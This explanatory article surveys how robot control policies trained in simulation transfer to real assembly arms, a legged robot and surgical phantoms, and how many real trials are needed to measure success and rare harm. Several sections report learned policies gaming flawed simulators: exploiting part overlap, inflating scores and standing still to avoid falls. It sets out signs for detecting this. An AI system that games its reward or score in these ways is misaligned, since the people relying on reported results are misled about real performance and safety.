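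On a real arm, the insertion policies fully inserted 100 of 120 parts and partly inserted another 10. The trials covered pegs, gears and electrical plugs, and the researchers shifted the target position given to the robot by up to 2 millimetres in each horizontal direction. Almost all the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. A penalty on overlap addresses neither problem, but simulating friction more accurately might help with both. All the policies had trained with the penalty, so the trials do not show how much it contributed to the successful transfer.

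Part of the success came from changing how the robot carried out the policy's commands. The policy outputs small movements, such as one millimetre down. Normally the controller adds each movement to the arm's current position, and if friction stops the arm slightly short, the shortfall remains. Tang and colleagues instead added each movement to the previous target, so the shortfalls accumulated until the arm moved. This brought the arm to within about 2 millimetres of its targets in free space.

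The method is less safe than the normal scheme when something blocks the arm. Suppose a peg jams while the policy keeps commanding another millimetre down, and the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. Under the normal scheme, the arm pushes with 1 newton. With accumulating targets, it pushes with 20 newtons after 20 commands, which takes a third of a second at 60 commands per second. The researchers developed a version that caps the accumulated effort to address this problem.

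The spring-like behaviour is itself a safety choice. NVIDIA's *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Industrial Robotic Assembly Applications* warns that the stiff position controllers common on industrial arms can cause large unintended forces. NVIDIA used the IndustReal methods with softer control on Universal Robots arms, which required the manufacturer to allow direct control of motor torque.

### From 80% towards factory standards

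AutoMate (2024), a follow-up system, trained a separate policy for each of 100 two-part assemblies. These policies are now the usual baseline. *Refinery* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2025) reports that their average success rate in simulation was 80.5%, and notes that factories typically expect at least 95%.

A policy that succeeds 80% of the time usually succeeds from almost every starting position in one region and fails from most positions in another. Refinery therefore maps success against starting position and gives the policy extra training where the map is most uncertain. This raised the average success rate in simulation to 91.5%. On the real robot, Refinery also starts each insertion from a position where simulated attempts tended to succeed.

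In hardware trials on ten assemblies, the AutoMate policies succeeded 76 times in 100, the retrained policies 92 times, and the retrained policies with chosen starting positions 97 times. Choosing starting positions by simulated success again means searching for high simulated scores, so it could have favoured positions that scored well because of the simulator's errors, but it seems to have helped in these trials.

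The robot did less well when it had to build a whole product. For one assembly with seven insertions in a row, the simulated success rate was 97.7%, but the real robot completed only 6 of 10 sequences without help. It succeeded at 65 of 70 individual insertions, or 93%, and a 93% chance at each of seven steps gives about a 60% chance of completing them all. Some failures also matter for safety, because the robot sometimes pushed hard enough to displace parts it had already assembled. A reward for completing the current insertion may not reflect that damage.

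In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) corrected the remaining errors on the real robot. They picked ten assemblies on which AutoMate policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. Without further training, the policies succeeded roughly 70% of the time on hardware, a figure inferred from the paper's reported improvement. The team then recorded 20 successful attempts per task and spent half an hour training a second policy on the robot. This policy uses images from two wrist cameras to add a small correction to each of the first policy's movements. Success rose to between 95% and 100%.

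The method works only if the gripper already holds the part firmly, the original policy succeeds at least some of the time, and the robot can detect success automatically. In these experiments, success meant ending within 3 millimetres and 5 degrees of the goal, which does not distinguish a gentle insertion from a forceful one.

The most recent of these studies, *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (September 2026), concentrates on the sensors. Wang, Chen and colleagues observed that joint readings are much the same in simulation and reality, but camera images and force readings are not. They therefore trained the network that processes camera and force data to predict how the joints move. Lighting and a constant sensor offset don't help predict motion, so the network learns to give them little weight.

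| Policies | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| IndustReal, insertion only | 88.6% for pegs, 82.0% for gears | 100 of 120, including plugs |
| AutoMate, in the Refinery trials | 85.0% | 76 of 100 |
| Refinery, same ten assemblies | 97.5% | 97 of 100 |
| AutoMate, in the SPARR trials | Over 99% | Roughly 70% |
| SPARR, after half an hour of real training | Not applicable | 95–100% |
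| Wang and colleagues | 96.0% | 112 of 120 |
| Wang and colleagues' baseline, which relies on estimated part positions | 96.4% | 93 of 120 |

This table is not a reliable basis for ranking the systems. On the two assemblies that appear in both the Refinery and the SPARR trials, AutoMate policies succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts in the Refinery trials and about 29 of 40 in the SPARR trials. The teams had trained the policies separately and tested them on different set-ups, and this alone changed the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

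Comparisons within one study are more informative. When Wang and colleagues left out the training on joint motion, simulated success fell by less than 5 points, but the gap between simulation and reality grew from 2.7 to 25.5 points. The two versions would have looked nearly equal from the simulated scores alone. The baseline's drop also has little to do with exploitation, because it received exact part positions in simulation but had to work with camera estimates on the robot.

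### A learned simulator with no record of falling

Overlap is a known fault of physics engines, and engineers can measure it. Learned simulators can fail in ways that are harder to see, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The model's public release includes 200 seconds of walking recorded in a simulation, during which the robot never falls.

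Singh rebuilt the network, trained three copies on this recording and trained a walking policy inside each copy. The networks predicted that the policies would fall in at most 0.2% of runs. In a separate physics model of the robot, built in MuJoCo, each policy fell in all 80 runs. Errors in the physics model probably did not cause these falls, because the original developers' policy fell there only once in 80 runs.

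The failing policies had also scored higher in simulation, at 3.8 to 5.1, than a policy trained in the released version of the network, which scored 2.1, even though that policy fell in only 10% of its physics runs. Singh found that the failing policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than the developers' policy did. The networks had no data on those situations and predicted that the robot would stay upright. Even when Singh supplied the true motion just before a fall, the networks predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

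Singh also trained new networks on a larger dataset of 6 million steps of simulated motion (about a fifth of it very noisy or random), but policies trained inside them did not walk either. In one network, the policy learned to end each run almost immediately, because the training method penalizes disagreement among the network's five parallel predictions and those penalties outweighed the reward for walking. Singh attributed some of the problems to design mistakes in the new networks.

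More accurate predictions did not always lead to better policies. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released network on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original over both one step and eight steps, but 13 produced policies that failed to make the robot walk.

The audit tested one simulated robot with one gait, using a physics model that Singh built by hand, and involved no hardware. Even the policies that could walk fell often, because an old laptop limited how long they could train. The results are good evidence that this kind of failure occurs, but they are little help in estimating how often.

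### What carries over to surgery and assembly

The lesson about missing failures should apply to any learned simulator. A network trained on recordings of smooth operations has no examples from which to learn when a vessel tears, and one trained on successful insertions has no examples of a cracked connector. A physics engine that models gravity, by contrast, can compute a fall that nobody has recorded. But an engine that leaves out tearing can't simulate a tear, just as the rabbit simulation couldn't show tissue coming loose from the jaws.

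Singh expects the problem of growing errors to carry over too. A learned simulator uses each prediction as the input to the next, so small mistakes accumulate. Networks trained only to predict the next step were about 10% more accurate than the alternative over one step, but had twice the error after 100 steps. Singh found the same reversal in three of the four network designs tested. An insertion that takes 5 seconds at 15 commands per second is 75 steps long, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how well a simulator predicts assembly, and a worse one for a surgical task lasting minutes.

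The failure rate itself should not carry over. A walking robot has to keep its balance, and a small error can make it fall within a second. An arm bolted to a bench can usually stop and hold its position, and when it inserts a peg, the walls of the hole help guide it. Surgery is harder in other respects, partly because bruised tissue may look normal on video, while a fall is obvious. A simulator trained on surgical video could therefore miss the injury even if the video included many examples.

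### Domain randomization

The most widely used remedy is domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass between simulated runs. If ξ stands for one set of properties and *p* for the range from which the software draws them, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}_\xi}(\pi)\big],$$

the policy with the best average score across all the versions. A trick that works at only one value of friction no longer pays.

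Varying friction during training can make a robot grip harder than it usually needs to. When the gripper lifts a one-kilogram steel block at a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must squeeze with 9.8 newtons. If training varies the coefficient evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, a policy that never drops the block has to squeeze with 16.3 newtons, two-thirds more than it needs in the typical case. A surgical policy that learned to do the same would grip every patient's tissue hard enough to hold the most slippery tissue.

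If the reward also penalises force, the policy may learn to use less force than some versions require. At 14 newtons it lifts the block in 87.5% of the versions and fails only where friction is lowest. An average score would not show that it fails every time on an oily part.

Randomization also cannot add physics that is missing from every version of the simulation. If simulated pegs can slip through walls at every value of friction, the policy can still learn to push them through. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that randomized policies can become too conservative and still fail when reality differs in a way nobody modelled. The IndustReal team varied starting positions and sensor noise but left the physics fixed, because they knew their robot's dynamics well and thought randomization might reduce precision. Wang and colleagues randomized the physics. Neither team tested the effect of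 randomizing the physics separately, so these studies do not show which approach was better.

### Restricting what the policy may do

Another approach accepts that the simulator is wrong in places and keeps the policy away from them. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, tried it on a soft robotic fish. Their simulator calculates thrust from the speed of the tail at each instant and ignores the swirling water left behind. For a tail that swings with amplitude *A* and frequency *f*,

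$$v = 2\pi A f, \qquad F_{\text{thrust}} \propto v^2.$$

A 20-millimetre stroke at 2 beats per second and a 5-millimetre flutter at 8 beats per second therefore give the same thrust. When a policy controlled the tail directly, it settled on the flutter, which the researchers had never measured in water. Capping the tail's speed didn't help, because the policy could reach the same speed with smaller, more frequent strokes.

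The researchers instead let the policy set only the parameters of a smooth, rhythmic stroke and capped the stroke's frequency. They had measured the fluid forces at 1 to 4 beats per second. In simulation, 97% of the restricted policy's tail motion (measured by the power in its velocity) stayed below 4 beats per second, compared with 44% for the unrestricted policy.

The restricted policy then controlled the robotic fish in a real pool without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets. It also lost some agility, missing all four targets to the side and rear and completing a clean figure-eight in only one of ten attempts. Maloney and colleagues never tested the unrestricted policy on the physical robot, so they cannot show that the restriction improved performance in the pool.

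In the pool trials, someone had set the frequency ceiling on the real fish to 6 beats per second instead of 4, and only 62% of its tail motion stayed within the measured range. A limit meant to keep a policy where its simulator is valid therefore has to be checked on the finished robot. A surgical team could similarly restrict a policy to the pulling distances and speeds at which the team has measured tissue, but the policy would then be unable to respond to an emergency that required anything faster.

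### Correcting on the robot or correcting the simulator

A factory that will insert the same connector thousands of times can easily set aside half an hour for training on the real robot, as in SPARR. The training requires spare parts, a clear space and a setting where failed attempts are acceptable. Surgeons cannot let a policy learn by trial and error on a patient, so this training is limited to phantoms and removed tissue, and the correction learned there may not suit the living organ.

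Teams that use a learned simulator can instead correct it with real recordings. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a simulator that generates video of a robot arm. The video can look convincing but show the wrong outcome, for example when an object jumps into the gripper before the fingers touch it. Before correction, the simulator overestimated success, most of all for the weakest policies.

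The researchers started the simulator from the first image of a recorded run and gave it the same instruction and the same robot movements. A second network, called a critic, then compared the generated video with what had really happened. In simplified form, it estimates the distance

$$W = \max_{D}\;\big(\mathbb{E}[D(z,c)] - \mathbb{E}[D(\hat{z},c)]\big),$$

where *z* describes the recorded motion, *ẑ* the generated motion and *c* the shared starting conditions. *D* is the critic's score, which may change only gradually as the motion changes. The critic learns to score recordings above generated video, and the simulator learns to close the difference. The recordings included failures as well as successes.

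For the physical tests, the researchers corrected the simulator with 80 recorded runs of a two-armed robot. They then trained policies in it for four tasks, including inserting a test tube, and tested each task 50 times. Training in the corrected simulator raised average success by 20 points over the starting policy, compared with 8 points for training in the uncorrected simulator.

Liu and colleagues kept the simulator fixed while the policy trained, and they acknowledge that an improving policy may reach situations the recordings don't cover. Given Singh's results, a team should judge a corrected simulator by how well policies trained in it perform on the robot, as well as by how well it predicts. In surgery, the main obstacle is getting the recordings, because the failures most needed to correct the simulator are injuries.

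| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising overlap | A geometric check on every simulated attempt | Wrong friction, slipping grips and any other error that involves no overlap |
| Domain randomization | More training, and policies that may be less precise or more forceful | Physics missing from every version |
| Restricting actions | Abilities outside the limits | Errors inside the limits, or limits set wrongly on the robot |
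| Correcting on the real robot | Robot time and a safe place to fail, for each task | Harm that the success signal does not register |
| Realigning a learned simulator | Real recordings that include failures | Situations that the policy reaches only later in training |

A team can combine these methods. The fish policy, for example, had restricted actions and was trained with fluid forces that varied by up to 20%.

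### Signs of exploitation

A reviewer who has no access to the robot can still ask the developers for evidence of the following:

- The policy succeeds in the simulator it trained in and fails in a second engine with a different contact model. It may only be fragile, so the developers should replay the same commands in both engines and find where the motions separate.
- Success drops when the developers count only runs with little overlap, or when they halve the time step. The final IndustReal policy passed the overlap version of this test, since its success rate barely changed between a strict limit of 0.5 millimetres and no limit at all.
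- The policy spends much of its time at speeds, forces or positions for which nobody has measurements.
- Its commands reverse faster than the real motor can follow. The unrestricted fish policy did this.
- Its score keeps rising while direct measures of the task, such as parts seated or peak force, stay flat or get worse.
- The simulator almost never reports a failure. The developers can test this by running a policy that they know fails on the real robot. They can also run one that they know works, which in Singh's audit was a better guide to a simulator's usefulness than its short-range prediction error.
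- The policy avoids the task. Two of Singh's most heavily compressed simulators produced policies that never fell because they stood still, and these ranked third and fourth of nine on the original measure.

The second engine is an independent check only if developers don't use it in training. If they keep retraining until a policy also passes in the second engine, they are selecting for policies that fit the errors of both engines, so they should hold back at least one test until they have chosen the final policy.

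## Testing surgical robots on phantoms

Surgical teams usually test a policy on phantoms before live animals. Animals cost more, give less repeatable results and raise ethical objections, as *A Review of the Advancements in the in-vitro Modelling* notes for stroke research. Two studies from late 2026 each tested policies both in simulation and on phantoms. In one, the success rate fell from 81% in simulation to 23% on phantoms. In the other, it fell only from 94% to 90%, but weaker versions of that policy lost up to 66 percentage points.

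### Steering a wire from the aorta to the neck

Doctors treat some strokes by mechanical thrombectomy, in which they steer a guidewire and catheters through the arteries to the brain and remove the clot. Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, trained a policy to steer the guidewire through part of this route. The guidewire had to travel about 425 millimetres through the aortic arch, the bend in the body's main artery above the heart, to one of two arteries on the right side of the neck. Steering it there meant taking the correct exit from the arch, avoiding the branch to the right arm and following the correct fork in the neck.

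The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning. Their simulator builds on stEVE, an open-source program that uses the SOFA physics engine to simulate procedures inside blood vessels. It represents the wire as a chain of flexible beams and the vessel wall as a mesh. The vessel shapes came from CT scans, and the software randomly scaled and rotated them during training. The team tuned the contact between wire and wall, including friction, until the simulated wire behaved realistically, but they give no friction value. They followed the method of *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy* (2024), which adjusted friction and wire stiffness step by step in vessels with rigid walls and no blood.

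The policy received only the two-dimensional image coordinates of three points near the wire's tip, the target's location, the wire's previous positions and its own last command. It had no map of the vessels and no force readings. From these inputs, it chose how fast to rotate and push or pull the wire from the end opposite the tip.

For the physical test, the researchers 3D-printed the same patient's arteries in hard plastic. A robot moved a real guidewire through them under fluoroscopy (live X-ray video), and tracking software extracted the three points from the video. The policy, which had never controlled this robot, reached the target in 81% of simulated runs but only 23% of 200 phantom runs (100 for each target artery).

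The policy's main weakness was that whenever it steered into a wrong vessel on its own, it could not recover and the run failed. Unfamiliar anatomy does not explain the loss, because the phantom had the same shape as the training model. Slowness does not explain it either, since only 2% to 6% of runs in any of the robotic modes hit the four-minute time limit, and the successful autonomous runs took a median of 59.5 seconds.

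Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors in control, tracking and physics accumulated along the route. This is plausible, but it can explain only part of the drop in success. Suppose the wire can go wrong at three places, with the same chance of success at each. An overall success rate of 81% then requires 93% at each place, and 23% requires 61%, so the policy would still have become much worse at each place.

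An earlier test with stEVE went much better. Karstensen, Robertshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation, Benchmark Environments and Simulation Framework for Endovascular Interventions*, trained a similar policy for a shorter route that ended in the arteries leaving the arch. The policy reached 98 of 100 targets in simulation and 97 of 100 in a rigid phantom under an ordinary camera. It also reached all ten targets tested under fluoroscopy, so X-ray tracking alone does not necessarily make a policy fail.

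Even there, the success rate did not show how much longer the policy could take in the phantom. In three example runs, the simulated wire entered each artery on the first attempt and reached its target within 11 seconds. In the phantom, the policy spent up to 82 seconds probing for the entrance to a carotid artery. Karstensen and colleagues blame the tracking, which is exact in their simulator but noisy and distorted in real images. The policy could recover from these mistakes because it could try again. In the longer task, a wrong turn ended the run, so the same kind of error may have lowered the success rate much more.

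Friction is another possible cause, since the training used no measurements from the phantom. A wire that sticks to the wall can whip round when it comes free and swing the tip past a branch. Tuning the simulator to the plastic would probably improve results in the phantom. But clinicians in the study said the phantom's friction was unrealistic, so the tuned simulator might not match an artery any better.

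### When a clinician shares control

The same study tested how much of the loss a human supervisor could recover. Thirteen people took part: ten specialists in treating brain vessels, a trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. They steered the wire to the same targets with different kinds of help from the same policy.

| Mode | Who rotates the wire | Who pushes and pulls it | Success |
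|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, without the robot | Clinician | Clinician | 100% |
| Robot, without AI | Clinician | Clinician | 95% |
| AI advice on a screen | Clinician | Clinician | 92–97% |
| AI rotation | AI | Clinician | 92–97% |
| AI forward and backward motion | Clinician | AI | 38% |
| AI steers a fixed section of the route | AI in that section | AI in that section | 92% |
| AI steers when the clinician chooses | AI while the clinician holds a button | AI while the clinician holds a button | 97% |
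| AI alone | AI | AI | 23% |

The two modes that split rotation from forward motion gave very different results because a guidewire has a bent tip. Rotating the wire aims the tip at a branch, and pushing sends it in. When the AI handled only the rotation, clinicians could stop before a fork and wait until the tip pointed the right way. An AI that handled the pushing could advance the wire before the clinician had finished aiming. The failures in this mode happened when the AI trapped the wire in a wrong branch and the clinician, who could only rotate it, couldn't pull it back.

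A supervisor therefore needs to control the movement that commits the instrument and to be able to undo a mistake. Clinicians could do both with the button, because the AI steered only while they held it down. They often switched the AI on in the aortic arch and off near the branch to the arm, sometimes after the wire had entered that branch. Advice on a screen left them fully in charge but was hard to use. The AI made many small back-and-forth corrections, and some participants seemed to stop following its suggestions.

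The 97% success rate is better evidence of the clinicians' skill than of the policy's. The clinicians reached 95% using the robot without AI, which is also how anyone who never pressed the button would have been working. If the researchers split the runs evenly between the two takeover modes, the 97% comes from 39 runs, and one more failure would have lowered it to 95%. The takeover modes were also no faster, with a combined median of 72 seconds against 64 for the robot without AI. Working by hand took 29 seconds, but participants always did this last, after two dozen practice runs in the same vessels.

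Fischer and colleagues argue that sharing control can make an imperfect AI clinically usable, perhaps permanently. *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), an earlier study from the same line of work, likewise describes shared control as the most realistic route to the clinic. The phantom results support the narrower claim that skilled clinicians can work around a poor policy if they can take over in time. One hope is that such systems will help less experienced operators, but these operators may be worse at noticing and correcting a wrong turn, and three non-specialists are too few to test that.

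### Taking a retractor from a surgeon's hand

In open surgery, an assistant often holds a retractor, a metal tool that pulls tissue aside so the surgeon can see. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take over a retractor that a surgeon had already placed. The robot has to grip the exposed part of the shaft without shifting the tool, because a small shift can let the tissue slide back.

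The simulator, built in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, contains a rigid retractor and a springy hand that gives way when the robot pushes. It does not model tissue mechanics. A scripted program that knew the retractor's exact position produced 500 successful demonstrations. Another 1,000 demonstrations started from a disturbed position and showed how to recover. The researchers used both sets to fine-tune π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that takes in images and instructions. No human demonstrated the task, and the policy had no further training on the real robot.

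A camera on the robot's wrist supplies colour and depth images, and software masks everything except the retractor before the images reach the policy. In simulation, the renderer provides an exact mask. On the real robot, an image-recognition program called SAM 3 finds the retractor from the words "metal rake". The policy also receives the direction the shaft's flat surface faces, so that it can line up the gripper.

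Two surgeons chose 50 retractor positions in a draped abdominal phantom. They photographed each one and recreated it for every version of the policy, so all versions faced nearly the same tests. The team counted a trial as "grasped" if the retractor stayed in the gripper after the surgeon let go, and as "held" if the tissue also stayed where the surgeon had put it. The simulated trials used a separate set of 50 positions.

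| Version of the policy | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the robot | Held on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice with images blanked out at close range | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half the grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No surface direction | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| No image mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing of the approach | 86% | 54% | 42% |
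| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |

Grasp success rates range from 80% to 96% in simulation and from 22% to 90% on the robot. The version without a mask came third in simulation but last on the robot, at 22%. With 50 trials per version, chance could explain gaps of a few points, but not a drop this large.

Removing the mask lowered performance by 6 points in simulation because the simulated background contains little that could disrupt the policy. It has no phantom, surgeon or operating room, and the unmasked policy was trained and tested in the same kind of scene. In the real room, the camera also picked up drapes, artificial organs and the surgeon, none of which had appeared in training, and removing the mask lowered performance by 68 points.

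This was a perception error. The masked and unmasked versions used the same arm, gripper and simulated physics, so a mistake in the contact model should have affected both. The unmasked policy missed 39 times, and in 29 of those trials the robot bumped into something before gripping, usually the retractor. An engineer who saw only the collisions could easily have mistaken this for a physics problem and might have spent weeks adjusting friction.

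The mask shifts the perception problem to SAM 3, a program that has to keep finding the tool when blood covers it or another instrument crosses in front. The phantom trials did not test those conditions.

Other rows in the table mostly concern movement. Without smoothing, the robot sometimes swung past the shaft before closing its gripper, and its success rate fell by 8 points in simulation and 36 in reality. Without a straight final approach, it tended to hit something before gripping the shaft. Wang and colleagues say both features help because they leave a margin for error when the real arm drifts from its planned path.

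The simulator was least informative about whether the retraction would hold. It contains no tissue, so the researchers instead measured how far the retractor's tip moved after the handover. In simulation, the version without a straight final approach had a median shift of 5.5 millimetres, slightly better than the full version's 6.7. On the phantom, however, it preserved the retraction less than half as often as the full version. The simulated figures cover only successful grasps, which may have made the weaker version look better, but a team that relied on them would have picked the wrong design.

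The full version also held two retractors that were not used in training, one with a similar flat shaft in 64% of trials and one with a round handle in 50%. Most of its misses with the round handle fell short of the tool, possibly because the policy underestimated the distance to the wider handle.

### Failed tasks and injuries

Neither study measured injury, and a 23% success rate does not mean that 77% of patients would have come to harm. The scores and the possible harms often come apart:

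| Event | How the study scored it | Possible harm in a real operation |
|---|---|---|
| The wire enters a wrong vessel and the clinician backs it out | Success, with a navigation error | A damaged vessel wall, or plaque knocked loose |
| The AI pulls the wire back out of the working area | Failure | Probably only delay |
| The robot keeps the retractor but the tissue slips | Grasped, not held | A lost view, or tissue sliding towards an instrument |
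| The robot touches the surgeon's hand | Missed | Anything from nothing to a crushed finger, depending on force |
| The robot holds the retractor where the surgeon put it | Held | Bruising, if the pull is too strong or lasts too long |

Wrong turns were common even in successful runs. The median was one per run for clinicians using the robot, with or without the option to hand over to the AI, and zero for those working by hand. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, cite thrombectomy complication rates of 1% for pierced vessels, 2% for tears in the vessel lining and 9% for clot fragments that travel further into the brain. Nobody knows how much an extra wrong turn adds to these risks.

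In the retractor study, the robot touched the surgeon's hand in 8 of the 400 trials in the table and the phantom in 4. Four of the hand contacts came from the version without a straight final approach, and one from the full version. The researchers report no contact forces, and the robot could not detect collisions as they happened. Its gripper can squeeze with up to 100 newtons, but a light brush and a serious pinch would both have been recorded as a miss.

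### What the phantoms leave out

The vessel phantom had no blood flow or pulse, and its walls could not stretch. Nine of the eleven radiologists still rated its realism at 4 or 5 out of 5, mainly for the shape of the vessels and the way the wire moved. Their ratings are useful evidence that the route was realistic, but not that the phantom reproduced the forces on an artery.

Each omission could change the result. A plastic wall pushes the wire back towards the middle of the vessel, while a soft artery can bend around the wire or let the tip dig in. Blood pushes on the wire, and each heartbeat moves the fork that the wire has to enter. A diseased artery may be rough, narrow and easily damaged. Some of these effects might make steering easier, so the phantom could make steering look either easier or harder than it would be in a patient.

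Like the phantom, the stEVE simulator does not model vessel deformation or the heartbeat. The drop from 81% to 23% therefore occurred between two simplified versions of the body, and the gap between the phantom and a living artery remains unmeasured. Even near-perfect transfer from simulator to phantom, as in the shorter guidewire task, would not close that gap.

The retractor phantom looks and feels somewhat like tissue, but it cannot bruise. In the trial, the surgeon held still while the robot approached, and the test ended shortly after the handover. In real surgery, an assistant may have to hold the tool for much longer while the patient breathes and the surgeon works around it.

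Measuring force would help connect phantom results with injury. Engineers can put a force sensor under a vessel phantom or on its inner surface. But Robertshaw and colleagues point out that there is no agreed limit for excessive force, because nobody has a practical way to measure these forces in patients and relate them to complications. They treat this as an urgent research task. The 0.5-newton limit in the earlier guidewire example was invented, and a real team would struggle to justify any such number. Robertshaw and colleagues also suggest comparing a robot's forces with an expert's, though no suitable method exists yet.

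### From phantom to patient

The position statement recommends making tests more realistic as a thrombectomy robot develops, beginning with rigid vessels of a realistic shape, then adding soft walls, and finally blood flow, a pulse and disease. The guidewire phantom is simple by that scale. The statement defends simple early tests on the grounds that demanding full realism from the start would slow research down. It draws on three rounds of anonymous voting by 22 experts, mostly academic researchers, and several of its authors also worked on the guidewire study.

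| Test | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | Real motors, sensors, delays and friction | Living tissue, and often soft walls and blood flow |
| Animal tissue or a human cadaver | Real tissue that can tear, and human anatomy in a cadaver | Bleeding, clotting and healing |
| Live animal | Bleeding, breathing, a heartbeat and injuries that appear later | Human anatomy and most human disease |
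| Patient | The outcome that matters | Rare complications, unless the study is large |

The order is only approximate. A human cadaver has more accurate anatomy than a live pig, but it cannot bleed. The experts recommended technical measures such as success rate and contact force for every stage before live animals. They recommended measuring pierced vessels, bleeding and other injuries only in living subjects. A team that stops at phantoms therefore has no direct evidence about injury.

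Researchers have already tested some surgical policies on real tissue. Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training* describes a system that succeeded on all eight gallbladders in tests outside a living body. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that simulation-trained policies pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal without further training. Its announcement does not include the number of failed attempts.

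*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and trained policies to imitate the recorded movements. They used a simulator of rabbit organs only to compare 31 policy designs, testing each in 16 simulated attempts. In simulation, the best design grasped and lifted the appendix and closed the cutting instrument on it in 81% of attempts. In the other 19%, the robot strained too hard against the opening where the instrument entered the body.

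The researchers next ran the chosen policy on a rabbit cadaver. The straining did not occur, but software meant to recognise the current stage of the operation from the video jumped to the final stage within about ten seconds. It had been trained on images that looked different from those of the test set-up, much like the retractor policy without its mask. For the live operations, the surgeon therefore indicated each stage by pressing a key. This precaution was justified, because the software later identified the same stage as the surgeon only a quarter of the time.

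The team also retrained the policy from scratch on 849 recordings from four live rabbits. The policy completed operations on three of four other rabbits, including cutting with electric current. On the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm before the policy had moved it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week with no obvious abnormality.

That week of observation would not be possible with a phantom, although Yee and colleagues looked only for gross abnormalities. The result provides little evidence about policies trained in simulation, because this policy learned its movements from living tissue. The sample is also very small. If the robot seriously injured one rabbit in five, three operations in a row would still go well about half the time.

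## Working out how many real trials are enough

Larger tests leave the same kind of doubt as the three rabbit operations, but less of it. In the retractor study, the robot built by Wang and colleagues gripped the tool in 45 of 50 phantom trials. That is a 90% success rate, but a policy with a somewhat higher or lower long-run rate could easily have produced the same count.

### The uncertainty in a success rate

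A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit a result reasonably well. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) uses a version called the Wilson interval for tests on a real robot:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The retractor robot's grip succeeded in 45 of 50 trials, which gives an interval of 79% to 96%. The robot preserved the retraction in only 39 of the 50, which gives 65% to 87%. In one test from the same paper, a robot seated a gear correctly in 25 of 30 attempts, which gives 66% to 93%. A factory that needs 95% success could reject the gear robot on this evidence, but it could neither accept nor reject the retractor robot's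 grip.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 real trials to measure a single success rate to within 10 percentage points. According to *Physical AI* (2026), reliably telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each.

Testers can reduce these numbers by trying both designs in the same situations, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared the full version with one without recovery demonstrations. Among the positions where both versions gripped the tool, there were 17 where only the full version preserved the retraction and one where only the other version did. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 experiments.

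Testers can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, provided they use a test designed for repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such a test needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size comparison. Stopping an ordinary test whenever the result looks good would produce too many false findings.

### Clean trials and rare harm

For harmful events, the count is often zero. If each trial has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is

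$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *How to do it*, an article on thyroid surgery, applies it to a surgeon's own operations to estimate the risk of complications that have not happened yet.

| Clean trials | Highest harm rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8%, or about 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |
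| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

If a phantom trial takes five minutes, including resetting the scene, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. A single harmful event raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

Such a test also rejects many acceptable robots. Suppose surgeons pierce a vessel in 1% of procedures and a regulator asks for 300 clean trials to show that a robot does no worse. A robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would pass only 5% of the time, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. A team should therefore calculate in advance how likely the test is to reject a good robot, as well as how likely it is to catch a bad one.

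The table assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up or operator can make robot trials resemble one another. In the retractor study, two surgeons each chose 25 of the positions. If outcomes for the same surgeon had a correlation of only 0.05, the 50 trials would give about as much information as 23 independent ones. Resetting the robot to the same position 3,000 times would give even less information about other positions.

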